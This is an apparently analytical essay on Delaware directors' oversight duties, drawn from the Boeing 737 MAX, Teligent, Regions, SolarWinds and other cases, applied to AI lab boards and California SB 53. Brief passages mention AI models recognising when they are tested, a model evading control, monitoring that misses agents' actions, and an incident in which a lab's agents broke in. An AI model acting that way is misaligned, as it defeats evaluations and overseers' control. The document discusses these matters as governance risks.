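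The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to tip its nose up in flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. The software could act on a false reading from a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

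Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but never discussed the MAX's safety between the plane's development and its grounding. When the board approved the plane in 2011, no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. The internal Safety Review Board collected engineers' concerns but had no reporting line to the directors. In summer 2018 a manager at the MAX factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Some such complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board. The company's own analysis had found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed pilots would respond within four.

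Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, first wrote to the directors a week after the Lion Air crash. In a half-page email, he told them "We believe the 737 MAX fleet is safe" and did not mention MCAS. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimated that the existing fleet would suffer a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the MCAS software. Boeing agreed in its own assessment, but management did not brief the board on the danger.

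On 12 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software from airlines and pilots. Arthur Collins, one of the directors, forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg and said he expected a briefing. Muilenburg told the board that the report was "categorically false" and blamed the flight crew. The directors first convened on 23 November, on a call that Muilenburg had described as optional. No minutes of the call exist. At the December board meeting, the crash came up during a five-minute review of legal matters. In February 2019, about two weeks before the second plane crashed, the directors formally put off any investigation of their own, in principle until the regulators had finished theirs.

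Muilenburg wrote the next day that management was contacting customers and regulators to "reinforce our confidence in the 737 MAX". On 12 March he attributed other countries' decisions to ground the plane to "public/political pressure", not "any new facts". The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Zurn noted that the board had not requested any of the updates Muilenburg sent in the weeks after the Lion Air crash. The directors "passively accepted" his assurances after both crashes.

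On 15 March Collins proposed that the board spend a whole meeting reviewing quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, he had opened every board meeting with product safety, before anyone discussed money. He added that the review should not suggest the board had lost confidence in management.

The board began its reforms in April by setting up a committee on aircraft policies and processes. At its next meeting, the board spent more than two hours on the MAX and examined MCAS critically for the first time. The heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft presented to the directors, which neither had done before. In August the board created a permanent safety committee, and in September a body to investigate employees' safety concerns and report them to the board. Attendance was poor at first, with only one director coming to more than half of the first committee's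 eighteen fact-finding sessions. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the Lion Air crash.

Zurn let the reporting-system claim proceed because Boeing's gaps closely resembled Blue Bell's. Boeing's directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the plane. Zurn answered that they had followed it to judge production schedules and revenue, not to protect passengers. Collins's email counted against the board because it showed that directors knew what a proper system would look like. Interviews with David Calhoun, the lead director, also counted against it, because he falsely claimed that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the fleet. The use of Collins's email creates a problem for directors who want to improve a weak system, since their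 proposals may become evidence that the board knew of the weakness.

Zurn also allowed a red-flag claim, which alleges that directors knew of a clear warning and consciously ignored it. The Lion Air crash was such a warning, and it was so widely reported that the board did not need an internal system to learn of it. Zurn criticised the directors for declining to test "the modicum of information" they received, even though published reports contradicted it.

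Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and the claims over Muilenburg's retirement package. The case against the directors then settled for $237.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law. In August 2026 she dismissed a later suit over a door plug that blew out of a MAX in flight, because by then the board was receiving information about quality and production risks.

### When some news gets through

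Teligent, a generic drug maker, is closer to the position an AI lab might be in, because its board did hear about some of the problems. McCormick (2025) recounts in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company nine letters about its manufacturing and testing between 2016 and 2021. The company then went bankrupt. No board committee was responsible for compliance with the FDA's rules, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mentioned the subject.

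After the first letter, the chief executive asked the chief scientific officer whether the slides for the coming board meeting should cover the inspection. The scientific officer thought they should not, adding that "we need to be aligned on what we say". The minutes do not show the board discussing the FDA's concerns until November 2017, more than a year later, when the chief executive said he did not expect the concerns to affect future drug approvals. By September 2019 the FDA had classed the plant as unacceptable and warned that it might withhold approvals.

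The directors argued that they had known about the letters, so they could not have utterly failed in their oversight. McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, replied that their knowledge showed only that management could tell the board about particular problems at particular times. She held that the board has not met its minimum duty if executives can "elect to report (or not)" on the company's most important compliance risks.

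Teligent had also hired outside consultants, one of which ran a mock FDA audit. According to the complaint, the board never invited that firm to a meeting or supervised its work. Hiring the consultants did not get the claim dismissed. An outside evaluation would protect an AI lab's directors just as little if executives commissioned it and kept the results to themselves.

McCormick called for somewhat closer review than Strine. Strine declined to examine how effective a system had been, but McCormick said that a court deciding whether a board had tried must look for "some indicia of effectiveness", beyond the fact that a system existed. The two positions are compatible if a court examines how a system was designed and ignores whether it caught the particular disaster. But a lab whose safety committee met once a year to watch a slide presentation would be at greater legal risk under McCormick's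 wording.

She dismissed the red-flag claim because the complaint suggested that management's framing had kept the directors from grasping how serious the letters were. Executives who play down bad news can therefore protect a board from a claim that it ignored the news, but the board can still face a claim that it had no proper way of learning about it.

The Teligent suit was easier to bring than most. A bankruptcy administrator sued in the company's own name, had access to management's emails, and did not have to show that asking the board to sue would be futile. The claim only had to be reasonably conceivable, a lower standard than Blue Bell's and Boeing's shareholders had to meet. The facts also remain in dispute. In *Alfred T. Giuliano as Plan Administrator for VJGJ, Inc. v. Jason Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) refused in August 2026 to let the defendants seek judgment without a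 trial on whether they had "utterly" failed to have a reporting system, but let them argue that part of the suit came too late.

### The executives' own duty to pass warnings up

Executives who hold back warnings can be liable themselves. In *McDonald's* (2023), a case about a head of human resources accused of ignoring sexual harassment, the Court of Chancery established that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. As McCormick summarises it, officers must try in good faith to set up information systems for their own areas so that they can pass relevant information to the board. When they see a red flag, they must deal with it or report it to more senior officers or the board.

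An officer's oversight duty depends on the officer's job, so a finance chief answers for financial reporting and a head of sales does not. McCormick accordingly let the claim proceed against Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer, who knew about the FDA's letters and allegedly failed to report them. She dismissed it against the finance chief, whose alleged silence about a consultant's bills had no clear connection to the harm. Like directors, officers are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, so even gross negligence is not enough.

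At a lab, the duty would fall most heavily on the chief executive and any officer in charge of safety, but it would not guarantee that a warning reached the board. Suppose a safety chief learned that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and told only the chief executive. Under McCormick's wording, the safety chief would have met the duty by reporting to a more senior officer. The chief executive would then have to deal with the problem or tell the board, but might sincerely believe that a new safeguard had solved it and so say nothing to the directors. Directors who want to hear about such findings have to write their own rule requiring officers to report them to the board.

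### What a lab's board would need

Courts have not settled whether to treat AI safety as mission-critical. If they do, these decisions suggest that a lab's board should start with a committee whose written charter makes it responsible for the safety of the lab's models. Boeing's audit committee had a general mandate to oversee risk, which did not help it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, so in a suit against the company's own directors, a court would want to know how the committee's information reaches them.

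The committee also needs to meet on a fixed schedule. Strine gave quarterly and twice-yearly meetings as examples, which may be often enough for an ice cream maker. A lab can develop and release a model between two twice-yearly meetings, so it would make sense for its committee to meet every quarter, before each major release, and within days of a serious incident. Strine faulted Blue Bell's directors for not holding emergency meetings once they knew of the recall.

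The board, rather than management, should decide what the reports must contain. Both Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors received good news without the evidence against it, so a lab's list would include:

- tests that the model failed, and tests that the staff did not finish;
- any test that an executive cancelled, with the reason;
- disagreements among the evaluators;
- outside evaluators' reports in full, and letters from regulators; and
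- incidents, and employees' complaints about safety.

Anthropic's policy already guarantees its board part of this list, while OpenAI's published governance framework guarantees none of it.

Finally, the board needs a way to receive safety information without going through the chief executive. The head of evaluations could meet the committee without other executives present, and employees could send any safety complaint to a director, whereas Anthropic provides this only for complaints about one officer. No decision described here requires such a channel, but Zurn thought the lack of one at Boeing had compounded the board's failure. A channel like this could have brought the factory manager's warning to the directors months before the first crash.

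A board that lacked one of these features might still have made a good-faith effort. Zurn warned against reading Blue Bell's failings as a "prescriptive list". She and Strine both stressed that directors have great discretion to design a system that fits their company.

### What the cases do not require

None of these decisions requires a board to have outsiders test management's data. Strine mentioned third-party monitors, auditors and consultants, but only as one kind of evidence that a board-level system exists, alongside a relevant committee or a protocol requiring regular reports to the board. In a 2017 case about coal ash pollution, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that directors had exercised oversight by relying on periodic reports from the company's officers.

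Zurn came closest to demanding verification when she criticized Boeing's directors for not testing what they were told. But that board was already facing a fatal crash and a newspaper report that contradicted its chief executive. The directors might have answered her criticism by questioning the engineers or opening an internal investigation, without hiring anyone to examine the software independently.

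Directors can meet their legal duty even if the company's reporting system fails. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of General Motors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. The board had a system for reporting risk, and the shareholders argued that it should have had a better one. Directors may also avoid liability when management deliberately hides information from them. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), executives had hidden the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim that a well-functioning committee must have known about it.

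A lab's board could therefore meet its oversight duty with a committee that receives thorough quarterly reports, all written by the safety team from its own tests. If those tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous ability, the directors would probably not be liable for missing it.

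## Which warnings oblige a board to look further

A working reporting system will eventually bring directors bad news. If they consciously ignore a clear warning and the company then suffers serious harm, a shareholder may bring a red-flag claim, which exculpation does not block.

Until a red flag appears, directors can usually take management's word that it is dealing with a problem. Recent rulings seem to differ about when directors must stop relying on that word. In September 2025 and January 2026, McCormick let claims proceed against the directors of a bank and of a property brokerage who had been slow to act. In August, Zurn (2026) dismissed *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, a suit over a plane that lost a panel in flight, although the directors had been hearing about manufacturing defects for years. All the rulings in this section came before any trial, so the facts come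 from shareholders' allegations and company documents.

### What counts as a red flag

A warning obliges a board to look further only if the directors knew about it. Will (2026), in *Marchner v. Riley*, rejected an argument that directors "should have" noticed out-of-date financial projections, because a shareholder has to show that they actually knew of misconduct. That knowledge can come from inside or outside the company. McCormick (2026), in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, found it reasonable to infer from a viral Facebook post and a memo to executives that a board knew about serious allegations, even though the board's minutes never mentioned them.

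The warning must also be clear. Zurn required signs "bright enough" to show the board that the company was breaking the law or heading for what Delaware judges call a corporate trauma, such as a large fine or a fatal accident. Judges disagree about whether a danger that breaks no law can qualify. Zurn described reports of lesser or more general problems as "yellow flags".

An ignored warning supports a claim against directors only if it resembles the later harm closely enough that ignoring it helped cause that harm. Suppose a lab's directors ignored a report that thieves could copy a model, and a paying customer later used the model to make a toxin. The report about theft would not support a claim over the toxin.

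Directors who have seen a red flag must respond in good faith, but the response does not have to succeed. Courts presume that directors chose their response honestly, and Will repeated the rule that claims fail if they merely "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action". But McCormick held that efforts do not count if they were nominal, deliberately slow and accompanied by concealment.

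### What Boeing's directors heard after the crashes

The two 737 MAX crashes led Boeing to rebuild its safety oversight. In January 2021 the company resolved a criminal charge by agreeing to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and by promising prosecutors to improve its compliance. The shareholders' settlement later that year required at least three directors with relevant expertise and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair.

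By 2022 Boeing's board was discussing airplane safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with technical or safety backgrounds, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The committee received registers of manufacturing risks, accounts of recent incidents and updates on a channel for employees to raise concerns. The company aimed to tell the directors about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received a yearly report on the main compliance risks.

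These reports included many problems. Boeing had laid off many experienced workers during the pandemic and was struggling to replace them. Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, kept delivering defective parts that Boeing's staff had to repair. Workers left debris inside aircraft, misplaced tools and certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. Management usually presented each problem with the measures it was taking in response, and in October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment to stabilize Spirit.

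On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

Investigators found that the four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. The fuselage had come from Spirit with defective rivets. Boeing workers took out the bolts and opened the plug to reach the rivets, a job nobody on duty that day had experience with. They replaced the rivets but did not put the bolts back. Nobody recorded the removal or inspected the plug after the workers closed it.

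The safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week. Regulators grounded 171 planes and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month. In March the FAA completed an audit that identified 97 alleged breaches of its requirements, some by Spirit. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 promises but eventually agreed not to prosecute, on terms that included another $444.5 million for the crash victims' families.

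Shareholders sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described their theory that a company should face stiffer liability if it misbehaves, reforms and then fails again. The reforms instead helped the defendants, because they supplied most of the evidence that the directors had been trying.

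### Why none of the reports was a red flag

The complaint described reports to the board and its committees over 95 pages, and alleged that nearly every one was a warning the directors had ignored. Zurn rejected these alleged warnings for several reasons.

| What the directors heard | What management was doing | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| The workforce was inexperienced and recruiting was the hardest in decades | Training | An ordinary business risk |
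| Spirit's parts were defective | Repair stations and a quality plan for Spirit | An ordinary business risk |
| Staff were repairing earlier mistakes and doing jobs out of sequence | Tackling the causes, such as supplier defects | An ordinary business risk in complex manufacturing |
| The FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action | Not described in the ruling | The complaint did not show that directors knew the letters concerned missing records of removed parts |
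| Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete | Studying causes, retraining staff and simplifying instructions | Management was working on it, and the reports showed no need for the board to act |
| Debris, unapproved parts and poor control of tools | Inspections and tool tracking | No demonstrated link to the door plug |
| Allegations of retaliation against staff who certify aircraft for the FAA | New procedures for handling complaints | No demonstrated link to the door plug |

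Several of these reports described conditions that contributed to the accident. The rivets came from Spirit, the repair was rework, and the workers lacked experience with door plugs. But knowing that inexperienced staff make mistakes is different from knowing that Boeing was breaking the law or that a particular failure was coming. A report had to meet every part of the test. The reports most relevant to the accident were too general, and some that described clearer breaches of procedure were about other problems.

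The missing records are harder to dismiss as a warning. The FAA requires manufacturers to document the removal of parts, but nobody documented the removal of these bolts. Directors received compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 showing that the FAA had opened investigations and taken formal action. The shareholders inferred what those actions were about from a 2024 plea agreement, which mentioned numerous FAA actions over removals since 2019. Zurn answered that nothing in the agreement implied the board had known this, but she did not discuss whether the directors should have asked.

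McCormick had been less forgiving about vague warnings seven months earlier. Directors in her case dismissed one email as "conclusory rhetoric". She disagreed, and added that even a board that saw the email this way might consider asking for more detail. A lab's directors who read that "a regulator has raised questions about our testing" would be wise to ask for more detail, although Zurn's ruling gives them a defence if they do not.

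The false certifications, which Boeing calls stamping problems, were probably the shareholders' best evidence. The 2022 report described retraining and a study of causes. A year later, management admitted that the error rate had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. It attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion and said it had significantly increased training and communication. Zurn saw this as a continuing risk, which management was "iteratively addressing". The directors were therefore entitled to accept a second round of assurances after the first had failed.

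Zurn adopted the phrase "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is" from the defendants' lawyers. She reasoned that the law is meant to ensure that boards receive detailed reports about danger. If each of those reports could later serve as proof of disloyalty, a board would increase its own legal risk by asking for more information. Reports of general risks may simply show that the reporting system is working.

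That is a good reason not to judge warnings by their volume, but it does not settle whether a particular report called for action. A serious finding is easy to miss among dozens of routine ones. A shareholder who wants to use such a finding has to explain why it stood out, which law it showed the company was breaking and how it led to the harm. Boeing's shareholders could not use the 97 alleged breaches to do this, because the FAA reported them after the accident and the claim depended on what the directors had known before it.

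The shareholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. They relied on a case about Massey Energy, a mining company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. In December 2022 management had marked staffing, quality and suppliers as yellow or red risks and had pushed back its production deadlines by months. The following April it told the board that the target rate was "proceeding with manageable risk". If an AI lab's board papers showed that releases were delayed when tests went badly, the lab would have similar evidence that its directors were not putting speed ahead of the law.

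Zurn dismissed the whole suit. She had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court and was sitting temporarily in the lower court, so her new colleagues would hear any appeal.

### Boards that knew and waited

Regions Bank's directors received a much more specific warning. In November 2019 the bank's former deputy general counsel wrote to the board alleging that overdraft practices adopted in 2018 violated federal regulations, according to the National Law Review. The directors hired a law firm to investigate, but the bank kept charging the overdraft fees. It later paid $191 million in penalties and refunds to settle with the federal consumer finance regulator.

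In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), McCormick let a claim against most of the directors go ahead. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and colleagues) explains that the bank's board had taken about a year and a half to end the practices. The delay allegedly gave the bank time to plan how to replace the income it would lose. The court reasoned that such a deliberate delay could reflect bad faith, because the directors may have put profit ahead of obeying the law (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

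Hiring lawyers did not protect the directors from the claim. Ducayet and Armbruster write in *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level “Red Flag”* that an outside investigation without timely correction does not automatically defeat an inference of bad faith. The whistleblower's position probably also helped the shareholder, because a lawyer who has worked inside a bank is well placed to say which of its practices are illegal. A former head of evaluations would be in a similar position at an AI lab. The directors tried to appeal early, but the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal in December 2025, according to Casemine's *Strict Limits on Interlocutory Appeals from Caremark Demand‑Futility Rulings*. The refusal allowed the claim to continue but did not decide whether McCormick was right.

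Her January 2026 ruling concerned eXp, an online property brokerage. Agents had accused two of its most successful recruiters of drugging and sexually assaulting colleagues at company events. One accusation spread widely on Facebook in September 2020. In October a top agent sent an eleven-page memo to executives, one of whom was also a director. eXp ended one recruiter's contract but continued to pay him a share of other agents' revenue, and it kept the other recruiter on. Glenn Sanford, the chief executive and chair, earned money from the business both men brought in.

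One director, whom the ruling calls the Whistleblower, collected accounts from 20 agents and raised the matter at two board meetings. Fellow directors told her at least twice to mind her own business. In April 2022 the company's outside lawyers advised the board to authorise an independent investigation, and she passed their advice on. Sanford told her the story would be a "three-to-five day newspaper phenomenon". The board chose an internal inquiry run by five employees, and later declined to renominate her. It suspended the second recruiter in February 2023, the day after victims sued the company.

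The directors cited the ended contract, the inquiry and the suspension as their response. McCormick thought these measures so weak that they supported an inference of bad faith. She noted that two of the inquiry's leaders had taken part in a disputed decision about one of the victims. The law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures* (2026) advises boards facing credible allegations to commission independent investigations, often with outside counsel, instead of limited internal reviews. At a lab, an inquiry into concealed test results would have the same weakness if the executives who approved the release ran it.

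### Warnings inside the board's own papers

A warning can come from the board's own papers, without a whistleblower. Clovis Oncology was testing a lung cancer drug in a trial where a patient's response counted only after a later scan confirmed it. Management gave the directors and the public a response rate of about 60%, which included unconfirmed responses. The board's papers showed how management had calculated the figure, and the directors did not object. In November 2015 the company published the confirmed rates, which were about half the earlier figure or less, and its shares lost around 70% of their value in a day.

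The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in 2019 because the drug was central to the company, the rule was clear, and the directors had allegedly seen management break it. Zurn cites the ruling to support the point that the oversight duty does not demand "omniscience", but the Clovis directors needed only to compare a figure with a rule to spot the problem. A lab's directors would be in a similar position if a safety report recorded that a model had passed, but its appendix showed that the testers had departed from a legally required procedure.

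In *Teamsters v. Chou* (2020), the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, received warnings over several years while a subsidiary was illegally repackaging cancer drugs in unsafe conditions. In 2007, a law firm reported gaps in compliance reporting. A former executive then sued as a whistleblower, and in 2012 prosecutors sent a subpoena. The directors signed public filings that described both the suit and the subpoena. The board's records gave little sign that the directors had followed up, and the court let the claim against them proceed. A board that pays for an outside review and then does not act on the findings may be in a worse position than one that never had them, because the review proves what the board knew.

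*Hughes v. Hu* (2020) shows that directors cannot rely indefinitely on a promise to fix a known problem. Kandi Technologies, which makes parts for electric vehicles, disclosed in March 2014 that its financial controls were weak, including its controls over deals with insiders and their associates. It promised to correct them, but three years later it announced that its accounts since 2014 were unreliable. In the meantime, its audit committee had met rarely and briefly and had let management decide how to handle such deals. The court allowed a claim to proceed that the directors had known about the weakness and failed to make a good-faith effort to monitor it. Kandi, like Boeing, had an audit committee and an outside auditor, but Kandi's directors had made little use of them.

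### When the trouble lay at another company

The suit against B. Riley Financial failed at almost every step. In 2023 this investment firm helped buy Franchise Group, a retail business run by Brian Kahn, a friend of the firm's founder and co-chief executive, Bryant Riley. Riley's presentation to the board used projections from January, although the firm had received newer ones three days before the meeting that showed earnings falling by nearly 30%. In November a co-founder of Prophecy, an investment company with ties to Kahn, pleaded guilty to hiding $294 million in losses, and news reports linked Kahn to the scheme. Riley said publicly that Kahn's denial was "good enough" for him. B. Riley eventually wrote off about $490 million.

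Will held that falling earnings and risky loans were business risks, and that the directors had no duty to police another company's compliance. The directors' audit committee had also asked B. Riley's usual lawyers to investigate whether anyone at the company had been involved, instead of relying on Riley's assurance alone. When the auditor objected that those lawyers were not independent enough, the committee hired a second law firm. Neither firm found wrongdoing by B. Riley, and Will decided that the two investigations ruled out an inference of bad faith.

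The Regions directors also hired lawyers but fared worse, because Regions allegedly went on collecting unlawful fees, whereas B. Riley's investigators found nothing the company needed to stop.

A lab might rely on a contractor to test its models or on a cloud provider to secure them. By Will's reasoning, its directors would not have to supervise the contractor's internal compliance. But if they learned that the contractor had falsified its tests, they could hardly treat that as the contractor's problem alone, because the lab's own safety reports would be unreliable.

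### Whether Boeing changed the law

Lawyers disagree about how to read the Boeing decision. Yim and colleagues at Fried Frank think it narrows the claim and returns to the older view that such suits should rarely survive a motion to dismiss. In their reading, Zurn let directors use their business judgment to decide how to respond even to reports of legal violations that had persisted for years.

The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) sees a reaffirmation of the settled law that directors who make a documented, good-faith effort to run an oversight system are rarely liable. Nelles, Traps and colleagues take much the same view in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, but their firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, represented Boeing and the directors.

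The outcomes are easy to reconcile because the facts differ. Regions' board allegedly knew that a practice was illegal and continued it because it was profitable, and eXp's board allegedly let a chief executive with a financial interest in the matter cover it up. Boeing's directors heard about defects from managers who were trying, with mixed success, to reduce them. Yim and colleagues acknowledge these differences and add that Boeing's board had been overhauling its safety systems for years and that the blowout caused only minor injuries.

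The two judges' methods are harder to reconcile. According to Yim and colleagues, McCormick held in the Regions case that warnings too weak to count individually could together amount to red flags. Zurn sorted Boeing's reports into groups and found a reason to reject each group. She did not ask whether an inexperienced workforce, constant repairs, false certifications and FAA investigations together indicated that the factory was likely to send out a plane with parts missing.

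This matters for labs because evidence about a model's danger often comes in pieces. One evaluator might report that a test ended early, another that the model seemed to recognise when it was being tested, and a third that a safeguard failed twice. Each report may not be alarming by itself, but McCormick's approach would give a board more reason to consider them together. Until the Delaware Supreme Court chooses between the two approaches, a careful board would plan for hers.

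### How long a board can accept "we are fixing it"

A board may accept management's assurance that it is fixing a reported problem, and Delaware law sets no deadline. In the eXp ruling, McCormick compared how quickly boards had acted in cases where the directors won. GoPro recalled a faulty product within days of videos showing the defect. McDonald's directors began wide-ranging reforms within a month of learning about sexual harassment. Another board ended unlawful billing within months of learning about a whistleblower's suit. At TransUnion, a credit bureau, some problems took longer, but the board had acted almost immediately on outside lawyers' advice and received regular updates on the rest.

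Boeing's directors accepted the lack of progress on false certifications for at least two annual reports, but a year and a half was too long at Regions. So the reason for a delay seems to matter more than its length. Directors can be patient if a fix is difficult and management is really working on it, but they have very little time if the company could stop breaking the law immediately and is waiting because the violation is profitable.

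Suppose a lab's security chief tells the board in March that the system for monitoring the lab's AI agents misses a tenth of what they do. No law sets a standard for such monitoring. Management presents a plan to close the gap by June. The board can accept the plan, and a figure in the report that the directors could check would help them later. In June the gap has not changed, and management says the first approach failed and proposes another. After the Boeing ruling, directors who believed this explanation would probably still be safe from liability, perhaps for a year or more.

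Suppose instead that the chief lawyer tells the board in March that the lab has missed a legal deadline for reporting a serious incident. The chief executive proposes to file the report in June, after a new model has launched. Directors who agreed would be in much the same position as the Regions board, because the lab could file that week and its only reason to wait would be commercial. Asking a law firm to study the question until June would not help the directors much.

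Directors also have less basis for relying on an assurance once they have reason to doubt the person giving it. If the security chief's deputy wrote to the board in April that the true gap was a third and that the chief knew it, the directors could not just ask the chief whether the letter was true. Section 141(e) protects only reliance in good faith, and a board that had read the letter would struggle to show good faith without inquiring further. Someone who did not produce the original figure should examine the monitoring logs, whether an internal auditor, another engineering team or an outside firm. No ruling requires an outside firm, but the eXp directors chose insiders against their own lawyers' advice, and that choice became part of the case against them.

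Yim and colleagues advise boards to move faster when a violation has gone on for a long time, threatens lives, could bring heavy penalties, or involves the company's central legal risks. A lab's most serious safety failures could meet all of these conditions, provided they break a law.

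## Whether AI safety counts as legal compliance or business risk

The business judgment rule normally protects directors who take a lawful business risk that turns out badly, but not directors who knowingly let the company violate statutes or regulations. If a criminal uses a lab's new model to shut down a power grid, the directors' legal risk may depend on whether the lab broke a law when it tested or released the model.

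### One briefing in 26 months

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks, and its main product, Orion, needed access to customers' systems. Russian hackers got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid malicious code in routine updates. The company discovered the attack in December 2020. It affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon, and SolarWinds shares lost almost 40% of their value.

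In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2022), shareholders alleged that SolarWinds' board paid little attention to security. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed the subject between the company's public share offering in October 2018 and the cyberattack. Neither of the two committees responsible for security reported to the board about it. One of them received a single briefing from management, in February 2019, and never held the follow-up it had planned. The company used the password "solarwinds123" from 2017 until an outsider pointed it out in November 2019, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had told the directors about the password.

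Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit. He agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for companies that provide software online, but he found no credible allegation that SolarWinds had broken the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had issued guidance on what companies should disclose about cyber risk, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither was a binding rule on how to keep hackers out.

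The shareholders therefore had to show that the directors had deliberately neglected a known duty. Glasscock thought the committees were genuine, and one had at least discussed the subject. He called the flow of information to the board "subpar", but that is much less serious than an utter failure to set up a reporting system. A prudent director should have been worried after hearing nothing for 26 months, but failing to ask was carelessness, for which the company's charter exculpated the directors. In a short order in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Mike Bingle* (2023), three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision for the reasons he had given.

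Blue Bell's directors had discussed listeria about as little as SolarWinds' directors had discussed cybersecurity, yet the case against Blue Bell's directors went ahead. Food safety law bound Blue Bell, and its board had no food safety committee, whereas SolarWinds' board had two committees for cybersecurity. Glasscock wrote that the lack of a reporting system does not by itself prove bad faith, especially when positive law does not cover the risk. An AI lab's board that ignored a voluntary safety standard would be in a similar position to a board that ignored the stock exchange's guide.

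### How reluctant the courts are

The leading case on business risk is *Citigroup* (2009), in which shareholders sued the bank's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. Chancellor Chandler wrote that the shareholders were attacking decisions that "in hindsight, turned out poorly for the Company" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2009). According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Citigroup* (2009), the ruling recognised a duty to oversee business risk but made a breach almost impossible to prove. Later judges have been less sure that the duty exists. Glasscock described the question as open and knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability on this basis alone.

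He also doubted that directors should answer for crimes that outsiders commit. In a 2021 case about a data breach at Marriott, the hotel group, the Court of Chancery had noted that the company was the victim of an illegal act, not the perpetrator. A lab could make the same argument if thieves stole its model. The argument would be weaker if a customer used the model to attack someone else, because the lab would have supplied the tool. It would be weaker still after an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke in.

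Glasscock did allow for an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith made them liable for a business risk. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that AI could provide one because some of its potential harms are so extreme. But Glasscock was describing extreme conduct by directors. A board that honestly tried to understand a danger but misjudged it would not fit his description, however many people died. The exception might cover directors who ordered staff to stop sending test results so that they could approve a release without knowing them.

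A shareholder would much rather avoid this argument and point to a law that the lab had broken.

### What California requires

*California SB 53* (2025) contains several such laws. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

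Each of these labs must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity, the use of outside testers and internal governance. The lab must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

The Act also regulates what a lab says about safety. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful unless the lab made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because the exception requires both, a lab that honestly publishes misleading results from a grossly inadequate test could break the law. Its directors would probably owe no damages if they had believed the results, but the company could still face a penalty.

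California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A lab whose model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are stolen need not report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death or injury.

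The size of the penalty does not limit what directors might owe the company. If they knowingly had the lab break the law, a shareholder could try to recover the company's losses beyond the penalty. But some breaches of SB 53 would be much easier to connect to a disaster than others.

| What a large lab must do under SB 53 | When | How a breach might contribute to a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Follow its own framework | Always | The lab skips a safeguard it had promised, and a criminal takes advantage |
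| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Always | Customers or officials rely on the statement and take too few precautions |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The delay lets the harm spread |
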